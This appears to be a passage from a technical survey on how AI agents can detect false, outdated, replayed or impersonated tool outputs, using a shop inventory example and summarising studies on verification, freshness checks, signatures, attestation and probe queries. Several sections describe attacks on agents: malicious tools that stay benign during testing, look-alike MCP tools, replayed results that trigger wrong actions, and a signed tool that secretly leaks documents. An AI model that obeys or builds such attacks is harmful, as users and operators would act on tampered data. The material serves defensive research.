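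The retry was more likely to succeed because the program altered only one output, so the second attempt could read correct data. A more controlled experiment used 24 questions about public data on penguins, cars and bicycle rentals. Each second attempt began with a new result for the figure in question. When that result was correct, all 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews of the earlier answer succeeded, but when it was false, none of the 96 second attempts did.

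Yet the agents in those 96 runs could have found the right answer. The program falsified only the answers to direct requests for the figure, so an agent that received a false average could have divided the sum by the count or read the rows. None successfully ran such a query. For the shop, this suggests that asking how many pieces are in each bin is more useful than asking for the total again.

Repeating the figure within a single output also helped. Each result in this experiment contained it three times, in different formats. When the program changed only one copy, the agents' first attempts were right on 20 of 24 questions, compared with none when it changed all three. A benchmark that leaves a correct copy in the output can therefore make agents look more resistant to tampering than they are.

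In a further test, the program could alter every relevant output, including those from later checks. In 101 of 1,572 runs, agents adopted a false answer after a relevant check. All the checks had returned altered evidence in 78 of these runs. In the other 23, at least one check returned an unaltered result, but the automatic analysis could match that result to the correct answer in only one run. The test therefore provides little evidence that agents ignore checks that return the correct answer.

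### Why a second source may add little

A second source can catch lasting faults that a repeated call can't. The shop could compare the tool's count with a hand count, which would expose all the false numbers in the table. This takes someone's time, and if the two counts disagree, the agent still has to work out which is wrong.

In *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026), agents check whether cloud systems match their written specifications. They must get results from two different tools before reaching a conclusion about any property. For example, they can read a program's logs with a logging tool and also open the log file directly on the machine.

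When one tool returned empty results, RIVA completed 50.0 percent of tasks and an ordinary agent completed 27.3 percent. RIVA also did better when every tool worked, with 43.8 percent against 28.0, mostly because it splits the work between two agents. Its lead was 15.8 points with working tools and 22.7 with a broken one, so only about 7 points are specific to the broken tool. Agents also often notice empty results without help.

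RIVA assumes that two different tools rarely fail in the same way. This assumption does not hold when both tools get their data from the same place. For example, if the program writes a wrong log entry, the logging tool and the log file both show the wrong entry.

Suppose the shop's inventory tool and a sales dashboard each show a wrong count on 5 percent of mornings. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 percent of mornings. So when the two agree, the chance that the count is wrong is below 0.3 percent.

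Now suppose both read the same database, which is wrong on a share q = 4 percent of mornings. Each also has separate faults of its own, with probability r, which bring its total error rate to 5 percent. If separate faults never happen to produce the same wrong number, the two agree only when neither has such a fault, and then

P(wrong | agree) = q(1 − r)² / [ q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)(1 − r)² ] = q

Agreement lowers the chance of an error from 5 percent to 4 percent, and a hundred more tools reading the same database would not lower it further. A majority vote can even make things worse. If the database omits a bin, the tool and the dashboard both show 20 pieces, and that figure wins the vote over a person's correct count of 37.

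Shared sources are easy to overlook because the tools can have different names and makers. Of the 91 silent failures that Singh and colleagues confirmed, 52 arose in a database's programming interface (API) and 25 in the software wrapped around it. A second wrapper might avoid the 25 wrapper failures, but it would still have the interface's limits.

Tao and Yin distinguish a new query from a new source. In their main benchmark, every check ultimately read the same tables as the original tool, so none of the 133 tasks tested whether an agent could find an error in the underlying data.

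### Checking an output against its underlying data

*RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. It first measured naturally occurring tool errors, using 1,229 runs from three benchmarks. In 23 to 41 percent of the tasks that depended on tool outputs, at least one tool reported success but returned a wrong output. The error reached the final answer in 82 to 93 percent of those tasks. This share is far higher than in *ToolGate*, which counted only cases where the agent had the right answer before calling the tool.

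RSure-Agent checks each tool output before it enters the agent's history. Every tool must return evidence of how it reached its result, such as the detection threshold, the outlines of the objects it found and the number of valid pixels. A program checks that the required fields are present, the coordinates are valid and the call doesn't repeat an earlier one. The agent's language model, working in a separate conversation, then compares the output with the image and the evidence. It can accept the output, request more evidence or reject it, and only accepted outputs enter the history.

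In one task, a tool measured the area of small vehicles as 506.6 square metres. All the program's checks passed, but the language model detected that the outline covered a swimming pool. With a corrected outline, the area was 34.2 square metres, within the accepted range of 29.4 to 35.9.

The verifier also receives a score for the tool's past performance on similar tasks. If s of n earlier calls ran properly and belonged to a task with a correct final answer, the score is

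(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Six such calls out of eight give a score of 0.7. Detecting changes between images scored 0.32, while one method of counting objects scored 0.93. The verifier is stricter when the score is low, and it still needs evidence when the score is high. The score is a rough guide, because a correct output counts against the tool if the agent itself later makes a mistake.

The table shows results with GPT-5, with RSure-Agent's checks and scores switched off and on.

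| Benchmark | Tasks where a wrong output reached the answer, off (%) | On (%) | Correct answers, off (%) | On (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | 95.5 | 69.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| ThinkGeo | 93.4 | 71.2 | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| TerraLogic | 96.8 | 75.5 | 26.4 | 31.4 |

The first two columns cover only tasks that contained a wrong output. The runs with checks on and off used different sets of tasks, so the drop of 21 to 26 points is approximate. Even with the checks on, a wrong output reached the answer in about seven in ten affected tasks.

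On EarthBench, the checks and scores raised the share of correct answers by 3.2 points, using 19 percent more tokens and 4 percent more time. An adapted version of Sun and colleagues' checklist method gained 0.4 points with 39 percent more tokens. CRITIC, which uses tools to check and revise a finished answer, gained 2.0 points with 64 percent more tokens.

Some errors remain because an output can be correct but incomplete. One question was about the mean temperature of the Sahara from June to September, but the available images ended in August. The tool averaged those images correctly, and the verifier accepted the result. RSure-Agent detected that September was missing, but no tool could supply the data, and it chose a wrong answer. Similarly, a list of bins would reveal that the inventory tool had left out a bin, but not how many pieces that bin held.

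The method also needs tools that return accurate, current evidence. Someone who changes a count from 37 to 46 between the database and the agent would have to alter the rows to match, which takes more work but may not be difficult. If the database copy is a day old, its rows will match the outdated count and the check will pass.

### Tools that behave well until it matters

A tool can pass every check while an agent is testing it and cause harm later. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,970 episodes built around this problem. Each tool has a normal and a malicious version with the same interface. The agent makes three test calls and then proposes a final action. The malicious version makes that action harmful only if a hidden condition holds. For one web search tool, the condition includes turning on an export option and turning off cross-checking.

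Their defence, VISTA-Guard, evaluates the final action based on the whole run. It counts signs of trouble in the test calls, such as warnings and objects returned under the wrong identifier, and combines them with the settings of the proposed action. A language model trained on labelled examples then estimates the risk, and the system rejects the action if the risk exceeds a threshold.

The best version, based on Mistral-7B, accepted 4.2 percent of malicious actions and rejected 5.0 percent of normal ones. GPT-5.4, asked to judge the full record without special training, accepted 22.2 percent of malicious actions and rejected 80.4 percent of normal ones. A comparison using Llama-3.1-8B shows that the system needs both kinds of information:

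| Information given to the model | Malicious actions accepted (%) | Normal actions rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test calls and final action | 4.6 | 18.8 |
| Test calls only | 12.8 | 41.1 |
| Final action only | 4.5 | 89.0 |

On unfamiliar kinds of tools, VISTA-Guard accepted 2.4 percent of malicious actions but rejected 25.5 percent of normal ones, which would disrupt many tasks.

The benchmark also makes the defence's task considerably easier, because the records of the test calls contain ready-made warnings and mismatch scores. In one example, two of the three test calls had already reported a changed checksum (a short code computed from the data) before the harmful action. A more careful attacker would avoid leaving such traces. VISTA-Guard would then have little evidence except the final action, and the version that saw only the final action rejected 89 percent of normal actions.

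A month of accurate stock counts similarly does little to protect the shop's agent against an attacker, who has to change only the number that would trigger an order. Spot checks on random days would probably miss that one change. A hand count is most useful on days when either the tool or the till records indicate that stock is near 40.

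## How can old or late information be recognised?

An agent can act on outdated information because the tool returned old data, the answer arrived late, or the world changed after a correct answer entered the agent's context (the text the model reads before each step). The most reliable check for all three is to compare the time the source measured the value with the time the agent acts on it.

### Measurement time and delivery time

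The age of an output when the agent uses it is the sum of three intervals:

age = (reply − measurement) + (arrival − reply) + (action − arrival)

Suppose the shop's agent uses a stock count on Friday to decide whether to order.

| Problem | Measurement | Tool's reply | Arrival | Action | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | Thu 8:00 | Fri 8:00 | Fri 8:00 | Fri 8:01 | 24 h 1 min |
| Late answer | Fri 8:00 | Fri 8:00 | Fri 18:00 | Fri 18:01 | 10 h 1 min |
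| Change after arrival | Fri 8:00 | Fri 8:00 | Fri 8:00 | Fri 14:00 | 6 h |

The program that runs the agent can record when the output arrived and when the agent acted, without help from the tool. These times are one minute apart in the first two rows and six hours apart in the third, so comparing them detects only the third problem.

The program can also record when it sent the call. If the tool reads the live value after receiving the call, the value can't be older than the call. The late answer is to a call sent at 8:00, so by 18:01 the count may be ten hours old and the agent should ask again. This reasoning fails if the tool reads an outdated copy or if someone replays an earlier answer.

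If a tool reports when its data was measured, the program can reject data that is too old. The right age limit depends on the decision. Suppose the shop never sells more than 28 pieces a day, and the agent orders more when stock falls below 40. On Wednesday, a day-old count of 97 means at least 69 pieces remain, so the agent can safely wait. On Friday, a day-old count of 58 means as few as 30 may remain, so the agent needs a newer count.

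The time of the last change can't replace the measurement time either. If nobody has bought anything since Monday, a stock count last modified on Monday is still correct on Thursday. An agent therefore can't determine from MCP's optional modification time how recently the source confirmed the value.

Version numbers can reveal old information without accurate clocks. The source raises the number at every change, and the agent checks before acting that the number still matches the one it read. An outdated copy keeps returning its old version number, so the agent has to get the current number from the original source.

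Even then, the value can change between the check and the action. *Atomicity for Agents* traces this problem in web browsers to the lack of an operation that checks and acts in a single step. An ordering system could offer such an operation. The agent would send "order 100 pieces if the stock record is still at version 17", and the system would reject the order if the version had changed.

| Remedy | What the tool or source must supply | What it can miss |
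|---|---|---|
| Maximum age | Time of measurement | A change within the permitted age |
| Version check | Current version number | A change between check and action |
| Conditional action | An operation that checks and acts in one step | A wrong value in the source |
| Re-reading before acting | Nothing beyond its usual answers | Old data that the tool returns again |
| Limit on time since the call | Nothing | Data that were old before the call |

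### Search tools that return old pages

Re-reading is the easiest of these remedies, but a new call doesn't guarantee new data. Chen, Canini and colleagues (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026) tested this with the web search services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to developers. They asked about pages on their own websites, changed the pages and asked again, using their server logs to see which questions led to a new request. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more. All three services also reused pages they had fetched for other customers, so an agent can get an old copy even the first time it asks about a page.

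A website can use the Cache-Control header to state how long others may reuse a copy of a page. Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings of this header, and the services largely ignored them. The main exception was Anthropic's service, which in mid-October began to refetch pages whose header forbade storing them. It did so consistently on the researchers' own sites but not on a public one.

Old information can persist even after a new fetch. After OpenAI's service had downloaded an updated page, about 60 percent of its follow-up answers were still outdated. Anthropic's service kept reporting a repaired page as broken throughout the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours.

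Of these services, only Anthropic's reported when it had retrieved a page. For about 90 homepages that change often, 65 percent of its answers came from copies more than an hour old, and 7 percent from copies more than a week old. A retrieval time is more informative than an arrival time, but it can differ from the measurement time, because a page retrieved a minute ago may display yesterday's stock count.

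Chen and colleagues also measured the delay without using timestamps. Every 45 minutes for about three days, they asked the services for numbers that only rise, such as the count of blocks in a blockchain, and compared the answers with their own log. Google's service was almost always current. OpenAI's was typically about one hour behind, xAI's eight hours and Anthropic's eleven. These figures may no longer hold, since the services' behaviour can change, as Anthropic's did during the study.

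A number that increases over time can also reveal delays in other tools. If the inventory tool returned the number of the last till receipt it had processed, the agent could compare it with the number on the newest receipt.

### Do models use the times they see?

Adding timestamps to an agent's context helps little if the model ignores them. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which a tool had already supplied information and the user then asked a follow-up question. The model had to answer from the earlier output or call a tool again. The 76 scenarios ranged from stock prices to published regulations, and the time before the follow-up question varied. People judged which choice was better, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where those judges clearly agreed.

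The score is the average of two accuracies, one for cases that needed a new tool call and one for cases that didn't, so guessing gives 50 percent. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55 percent. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, even when the old information was still good. Most models also made more calls in longer conversations, which suggests they used message count as a rough measure of elapsed time.

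Telling the models to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed examples helped some reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, and further training greatly improved the small open models the researchers tried. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked (2026)* reports a similar difficulty with stored memories. An agent with a limited number of checks was given a signal of each memory's freshness, but this did not measurably direct its checks to the outdated memory that mattered. The test covered only one kind of signal in one memory store, but both results favour having ordinary software compare the times and reject outputs that are too old, so that the check doesn't depend on the model's attention.

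### A feed that has stopped changing

When a tool supplies neither times nor version numbers, repeated values can reveal that it has frozen. Suppose a healthy tool returns the same value as on the previous call with probability 0.6, whatever happened before. A frozen tool does so every time. A repeat is then 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as likely if the tool has frozen, so it adds

ln(1 / 0.6) = 0.51

to a CUSUM. With the threshold of 6.91 from the earlier examples, the alarm sounds after 14 repeats in a row. If the healthy value repeats with probability 0.98, each repeat adds only 0.0202 and the alarm takes about 342 repeats.

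These settings are cautious. On average, a healthy tool triggers a false alarm about once every 3,200 calls in the first case and once every 50,000 in the second. An operator who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 calls could lower the limits to 12 and 151 repeats, but 151 is still more calls than most agents make to one tool in a single run.

Calling the tool more often doesn't shorten the wait. Suppose the true value changes at random moments, λ times an hour on average, and never returns to an earlier value. The chance of no change in the τ hours between two calls is e^(−λτ), so a repeat adds

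ln(1 / e^(−λτ)) = λτ

This is the number of changes expected between the two calls. The alarm therefore sounds once about seven changes should have occurred. For a value that changes once an hour, that takes about seven hours, whether the agent calls every minute or every half hour.

The shop's stock count changes on most days, which makes a freeze easier to detect. If a healthy count repeats on 5 percent of mornings, each repeat adds ln 20 = 3.00 to the sum. The frozen tool repeats Tuesday's 97 on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, which brings the sum to 8.99 and raises the alarm on Friday, when the shop needs to order. After a closing day without sales, even a healthy tool is certain to repeat its value, so that repeat should add nothing.

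A single changed value shows that the feed isn't frozen and resets the sum to zero, but the feed could still have a constant lag. The shop's lagging copy repeats a value only once, when the lag begins, and then changes as often as the true count. To detect the lag, the agent needs an event whose time it knows. For example, if 100 pieces arrived before Monday's count but the number doesn't rise until Tuesday, the feed is probably a day behind.

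### Old outputs in the agent's context

Text an agent has already read can become outdated even if its tools always return current data. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested ways of dealing with this on ConcordBench, a set of 40 HotpotQA questions whose source documents are files. Each time, the agent reads a file with one or more facts replaced, and the test program restores the correct text immediately afterwards. The final answer has to match the restored file, but the agent's context still contains the old text.

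The researchers compared four methods. The first left the old output in place. The second added an alert to the next tool output, naming the file that had changed. The third required the agent to look at a diff, which shows the old and new text together, before answering. The fourth, their own system Concord, corrects the old passage in the context if the change is small. If the change is larger, it removes the passage and prompts the agent to reread the file.

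| Model | Old output left in place | Alert | Diff | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 of 40 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 of 40 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 of 40 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the files were right from the start, so the wrong answers in the table come from the outdated text. The alert worked mainly when it led the agent to read the file again. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file, but in only 6 of the other 22. The diff was more effective, but Concord used 46 percent fewer tokens across the three models.

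The perfect score depends on favourable conditions. Every change went through one editing tool, which Concord monitored, and a checksum of the file's contents served as a version number. A database or web service would have to notify Concord of changes or let it check the version repeatedly. Concord also doesn't correct summaries or plans that the agent has already based on the old text.

Liu and colleagues call an output stale only if a new read of the same resource would return something different. A check based on this definition can't detect data that was already old at the source. For example, a count from an outdated copy passes if rereading that copy gives the same count.

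Old and new versions of a fact can also appear together. *StaleBench (2026)* studied this in agents' long-term memory. When timestamps were clean, rules based on them usually put the current version first, except for the facts that changed most often. The rules also left the older version in the context, where it contradicted the newer one. How the model used the facts then depended on details such as their order and whether the prompt showed the year. Removing the older version avoids the contradiction, as long as the memory system can match both entries to the same fact.

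### Outdated maps

An agent that can see the current state should be able to recognise outdated memories by comparison. Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this in *When Memory Lies* with vision-language models, which read both text and images. Each model had a memory of 64 squares on a frozen lake, each marked as safe ice or a hole. The researchers changed some of the squares, showed the model the current lake as either a list of squares or a coloured picture with coordinates, and asked which memories were outdated.

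When given the list, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1 all had F1 scores above 0.88. When given the picture, their scores ranged from 0.887 for Qwen to 0.067 for GLM. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.598 and Claude's by 0.134. Qwen's result shows that the pictures were readable.

GLM seems to have relied on its memory instead of the picture. When the memory marked a square as safe, GLM called the memory outdated in 5.0 percent of cases where the square was still safe and 4.5 percent of cases where it had become a hole. Claude's rates were 1.4 and 92.5 percent. GLM's explanations expressed no uncertainty, although they often described squares that weren't in the picture. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has checked its memory against the picture.

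The researchers then had the models cross the lake, using the list of current squares. These are GPT-4o's results over 250 attempts per row, with changes grouped in one part of the lake:

| Memory given to GPT-4o | Reached the goal (%) | Fell into a hole (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked old memory | 14.4 | 74.4 |
| No memory | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| Memory after the model removed entries it judged outdated | 32.8 | 31.6 |

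The old memory more than doubled the deaths, even though the model also had the correct list. With unchecked memory, fatal attempts ended after 8.5 steps on average, while successful crossings took 14.5, which suggests that the model followed the memory straight into holes.

The effect was smaller for some other models. Qwen fell into a hole in 12 percent of attempts with old memory and 8 percent with none. The test also favours having no memory, because the agent can always see the whole lake. In a larger world, memory would provide information about places out of view, but the agent could not check it against a current observation.

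### Screens that change while the agent thinks

Computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard, face the same problem within seconds. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents (2026)* reports an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action across ten desktop tasks. In that time, a page can finish loading, a button can move or a message can disappear.

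Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, argue that this total delay doesn't explain why an action fails. They record when the screen changes, when the agent receives a new observation, when its decision becomes final and when the application receives the action. With these four times, they distinguish four failures:

- **Missed:** the relevant information disappears before the agent observes it.
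- **Stale:** the agent decides from an old observation although a newer one is available.
- **Invalidated:** the decision is correct when it becomes final, but the screen changes before the action arrives.
- **Late:** the action arrives after the deadline.

Chen and Wang ran each task both with the screen paused while the agent was thinking and with the screen live. In a third condition, the agent saw the same changes as in the live test, but its original response remained valid. In one task, a notification disappeared after 4 seconds, and the agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, took 5.3 seconds to respond. It always succeeded when the response stayed valid and always failed live. In another task, the agent had to click a balloon moving at 8 pixels a second. It met the deadline but again failed every live attempt because it clicked where the balloon had been.

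A newer observation can fix such a click without a faster model. Chen and Wang compared executing the original action, restarting the model with a new screenshot, and keeping the decision but updating its details from the latest screenshot. The table gives success rates in percent over 100 trials.

| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the details |
|---|---|---|---|
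| Balloon moves 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Restarting added as much as 6.1 seconds, and the balloon moved again in that time. Updating the details took about a thousandth of a second. The same approach could work for the shop. Just before sending an order, a program could fetch the count again and check whether it is still below 40, without waiting for the model to repeat its reasoning.

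The updates in these experiments are specific to each task and can't repair a decision that is no longer right. When a trading signal reverses, for instance, the agent has to decide again.

NightWatch, the system presented in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026), takes a more general approach. It uses a small model to watch the screen while the agent's main model is thinking. The small model answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the intended button is still there. Depending on the answers, NightWatch interrupts the main model or cancels an action that no longer fits the screen. After an action, it makes the agent wait until the screen has settled before looking again. It needs only screenshots, so the application doesn't have to supply times, versions or notifications.

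On 100 desktop tasks with a large model, NightWatch reduced stale actions from 17.4 to 8.3 percent of steps. The share of time wasted on waiting, premature screenshots and stale actions fell from 16.3 to 7.7 percent. Task success was about the same, at 68.0 percent compared with 66.3 percent. NightWatch rarely cancelled actions in these tasks, and most of the time saved came from timing the next screenshot better.

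On 49 web tasks with frequently changing pages, the success rate rose from 39.5 to 44.2 percent. The gain is uncertain because results varied by 4 to 5 points between runs, and there was no gain with a smaller main model. Cancelling actions did matter here, since without it the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6 to 15.9 percent.

A simpler check compares the pixels around the target once, just before a click. In the same web tasks, it lowered the success rate to 33.3 percent. Su and colleagues attribute this to harmless updates, which the check can't distinguish from changes that make the click wrong. Version numbers have the same weakness when a routine change raises them. NightWatch's questions address this problem, but NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the main model can respond, because each decision is outdated before the agent can act.

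## Can signatures, nonces and test queries expose replaced outputs?

Cryptographic checks can expose an output that someone altered, replayed or sent from the wrong server, even when the content looks normal. They can't show that the value was correct when the server sent it. Test queries with known answers partly address this by checking how a tool behaves.

### How a call reaches its server

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called the client connects the agent to one or more servers. In the sequence *ETDI* (2025) describes, the client requests and receives tool definitions from each server, the language model picks a tool, the client sends the call to the matching server, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The definitions contain nothing that lets the client verify who wrote them or whether someone has changed them.

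A second server can therefore offer a tool that looks just like the shop's inventory tool. Anbiaee and Dadkhah (2026) tested this on five LLM-based clients in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*. Their attacker only runs another MCP server and chooses its tools' descriptions. Depending on the model, the client picked the attacker's tool, asked for clarification or chose inconsistently.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so each request is now independent and any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A simple numeric identifier, such as the 1 in the announcement's example request, lets the client match replies to calls, but an attacker can easily guess or copy it. An encrypted connection stops outsiders from changing messages on the network, but a cache, queue or gateway at either end can still replace a result. Each message therefore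 needs its own proof that it is authentic.

### Signatures, nonces and request hashes

To sign an answer, a server computes the answer's hash, a short code that changes if one digit of the answer changes. The server then turns the hash into a signature with a private key that only it holds. The agent's program checks the signature with the matching public key. If a gateway has changed 37 to 46 in the answer, the check fails.

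A valid signature doesn't show when the server signed the answer. If a cache returns Monday's answer on Wednesday, the signature is still valid. To detect this, the agent's program sends a nonce, a random number used only once, with each call, and the server includes it in the signed answer. The program rejects Monday's answer because it contains an old nonce. Control engineers detect replays in a similar way, by adding random signals to their commands.

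One gap remains. A dishonest gateway could pass on the nonce but change the question, so that the server signs a fresh and correct answer about another product. The server can close this gap by also signing a hash of the request it received. The signature then covers three things:

(hash of the request, nonce, answer)

The table shows which false outputs the shop's agent would reject on Friday.

| What happens | Signature only | With nonce | With nonce and request hash |
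|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway changes 37 to 46 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Cache returns Monday's 118 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Gateway asks about another product | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Server reads a day-old copy and signs 58 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Intruder on the server signs 46 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The last two outputs pass because they come from the server and answer the right question. Signing earlier would help. If the warehouse database signed each count together with its measurement time, the agent could recognise the day-old copy. An intruder on the tool's server would also be unable to change 37 to 46, though an intruder in the database still could.

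*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes protections of this kind for MCP. Each message carries the server's name, a timestamp, a nonce and a keyed hash, which only someone with a secret key can compute. The client rejects any message that is more than 30 seconds old or repeats one of the last 1,000 nonces from that server. But the timestamp dates the message, not the measurement, so a day-old count in a new message passes. During the transition, clients would by default warn the user about servers without these protections but still accept them.

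### Genuine results in the wrong task

Zhi and colleagues tested how agents behave without a check that each tool result belongs to the current task. They saved a genuine result from one task and delivered it unchanged to an agent working on another. Across eight models, three agent frameworks and seven kinds of task, the agents left the system in a wrong state in 64.9 percent of trials on average. The rate ranged from 1.9 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the choice of framework made little difference.

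The instructions seem to have made some of these errors easier to make. In one email task, they let the agent act on an approved item already visible in the session if its own check was still running. The results therefore don't show how often agents would misuse a misplaced result without such permission.

Checking that a result names the right object isn't enough. In the longest test, Qwen3.8-Max shared a file based on an approval for a different file in only about 2 of 30 trials. But when the replayed approval named the right file but was no longer valid, the model shared the file every time.

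In a further test, the researchers added the result's age and two version markers to replayed results and either showed these fields to GPT-5.5 or hid them. With highly stale results, the model avoided the wrong action in four of ten trials when it could see the fields and in none when it couldn't. With fresher results from the wrong task, it acted wrongly in every trial, whether or not it could see the fields. Ten trials are too few to measure the benefit precisely, but the model clearly can't be the only safeguard. Telling it outright that the approval had been withdrawn worked better, reducing the wrong actions to two in ten.

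Resistance to prompt injection didn't protect the agents either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ignored a command hidden in the replayed result in every valid trial, but without the command, it acted on the same result every time.

Zhi and colleagues then moved the decision from the model to the gateway between the agent and its tools. They tried three rules:

- **Call identifiers:** the gateway delivers a result only if it carries the identifier of the call that is waiting for an answer.
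- **Single-use tickets:** every action that changes something needs an unused ticket from the current session.
- **State numbers:** the gateway checks the object's version number and blocks actions based on a result with an older one.

In the tests, each rule eliminated the errors and blocked no legitimate action. However, tickets and state numbers are checked only when the agent acts, so the agent can still read the replayed result. They would not help the shop, where a replayed count of 118 causes harm by preventing an order. Call identifiers would help, because the agent would never see the count. But an attacker who controls the message can change the identifier too, unless a signature covers it.

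### Which software produced the answer?

An intruder who replaces the program on a server may be able to keep using the server's key. Attestation addresses this by proving which software is running. It often relies on a security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). As each component starts, the chip adds its hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

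The final value depends on every component and their order. When a verifier sends a nonce, the chip signs it together with the registers, producing a signed statement called a quote. The verifier then compares the registers with known good values.

A quote can also cover an output. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) added the hash of an agent's recorded result to one of the registers. When Sokolov substituted another result, the verifier rejected the quote. In this test the verifier knew the hash of the right result in advance, which is impossible for a new stock count. Sokolov also describes an untested alternative, signing the hash of the result alongside the nonce. If a tool did this, the agent could check the answer it received against the signed hash.

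The same work found a serious gap in Project Veraison, an open-source reference verifier. Two of its schemes, both for TPMs, checked the signature and the registers but never compared the nonce. The verifier's report still showed the current session's nonce, as if the check had taken place. An attacker who had captured one good quote could therefore replay it after compromising the machine. Three Veraison schemes for other hardware did compare the nonce.

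Sokolov's fix passes the nonce from the quote to the verifier's rules and adds a rule that compares it with the expected nonce. With the fix, the verifier accepted a quote in its own session and rejected the identical bytes in a later session. Sokolov ran this test for one of the two schemes, on an emulated chip, and found the gap in the other scheme by reading its code. In July 2026, a Veraison maintainer approved a change that makes the nonce available and adds replay tests but doesn't include the comparison rule.

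A valid attestation can quickly become outdated, because someone may replace the software between the check and the call. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties attestation to individual calls. For a risky call, a verifier checks the server's software and a second service issues a short-lived permit that specifies the caller, tool, object and allowed parameters. A gate in front of the tool checks the permit and the age of the attestation just before the tool runs. For actions with major consequences, the server must also return a receipt that ties the request to a hash of the result.

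The researchers removed one protection at a time and repeated 190 simulated attacks:

| Protection removed | Attacks let through | What became possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| Proof of the caller's identity | 20 | Using copied credentials |
| Freshness checks | 20 | Changing the software after the check, or reusing an old check |
| Limits on forwarding | 30 | Passing the call to undeclared services |
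| Attestation | 30 | Running replaced or compromised software |
| Receipts | 40 | Omitting or forging the receipt |

The totals depend on how many attacks of each kind the researchers wrote, so they don't show which protections matter most. Without freshness checks, 20 of 190 attacks succeeded. Every scenario ran ten times, so this is the total one would expect if two kinds of attack succeeded every time.

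The gate's protection depends heavily on how recent the attestation is. When the gate accepted attestations up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every simulated attack that changed the software between check and use. With a 500-millisecond limit it blocked 60 percent, and with a 5-second limit it blocked none. An attestation made only when the agent connects would therefore give little protection to a call made several minutes later.

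In a separate set of agent tasks, the full system raised the 95th-percentile delay for normal calls from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds. The main experiments used simulated attestation, so real hardware may be slower. The protection fails if an attacker can reach the tool without passing through the gate.

### Approved software with a hidden routine

Attestation compares the running program with an approved version, but the approved version may be malicious. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a text-recognition tool that does its job but secretly keeps documents from earlier calls. It later adds them to a request to an address it is allowed to contact. The publisher's signature is valid because it covers the hidden routine along with the rest of the code. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a recent defence that limits which files and addresses a tool can reach, failed to stop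 the leak in every trial.

This work concerns leaked data, but the same limit applies to false outputs. If an approved inventory tool contained a routine that added 9 pieces whenever stock fell below 40, its software would still match the approved version. The server would sign the false count with its proper key and include a fresh nonce and the correct request hash.

### Test queries with known answers

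A test query could expose such a routine without anyone reading the code. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores a set of queries and a tool's answers to them while the tool is trusted. Later, it resends a random selection of those queries, removes details that always vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and compares the new answers with the stored ones.

ProbeID scores the difference between each pair of answers from 0 (identical) to 1, then averages the scores. It accepts a single tool if the average is below a limit. If several tools are presented as the right one, it picks the closest match if that match is close enough and clearly closer than the next. Otherwise it picks none.

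The number of queries needed depends on how often the false tool gives a wrong answer. If it does so on a share φ of inputs, the chance that m random queries include at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − φ)^m

With eight queries, the chance is 73 percent at φ = 0.15 and 94 percent at φ = 0.30. In live tests with an adding tool, ProbeID identified the right tool in 73 and 93 percent of trials. If the false tool were wrong on only 1 percent of inputs, a 95 percent chance would require about 300 queries.

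These figures assume that a healthy tool always repeats its answers. To allow for noise, Chen and colleagues also derive a more cautious bound. Suppose N tools claim to be the right one, one of them is, and every false tool differs from the stored answers by at least γ more than the right one on average. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below δ, it is enough that

m > (2/γ²) ln(2N/δ)

With nine tools, γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, this gives 131 queries to each tool. With 90 tools it gives only 182 each, so flooding a registry with impostors is not a very effective attack. Smaller differences take many more queries to detect. With γ = 0.1, nine tools would require 1,178 queries each.

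In the main benchmark, eight impostors copied the right tool's description and either changed values in its answers or left out a field. Methods that choose by description found the right tool about one time in nine, the same rate as guessing. ProbeID found it in 95.6 percent of cases with at most 12 queries. In the remaining cases, an impostor gave the same answers as the right tool to every available query.

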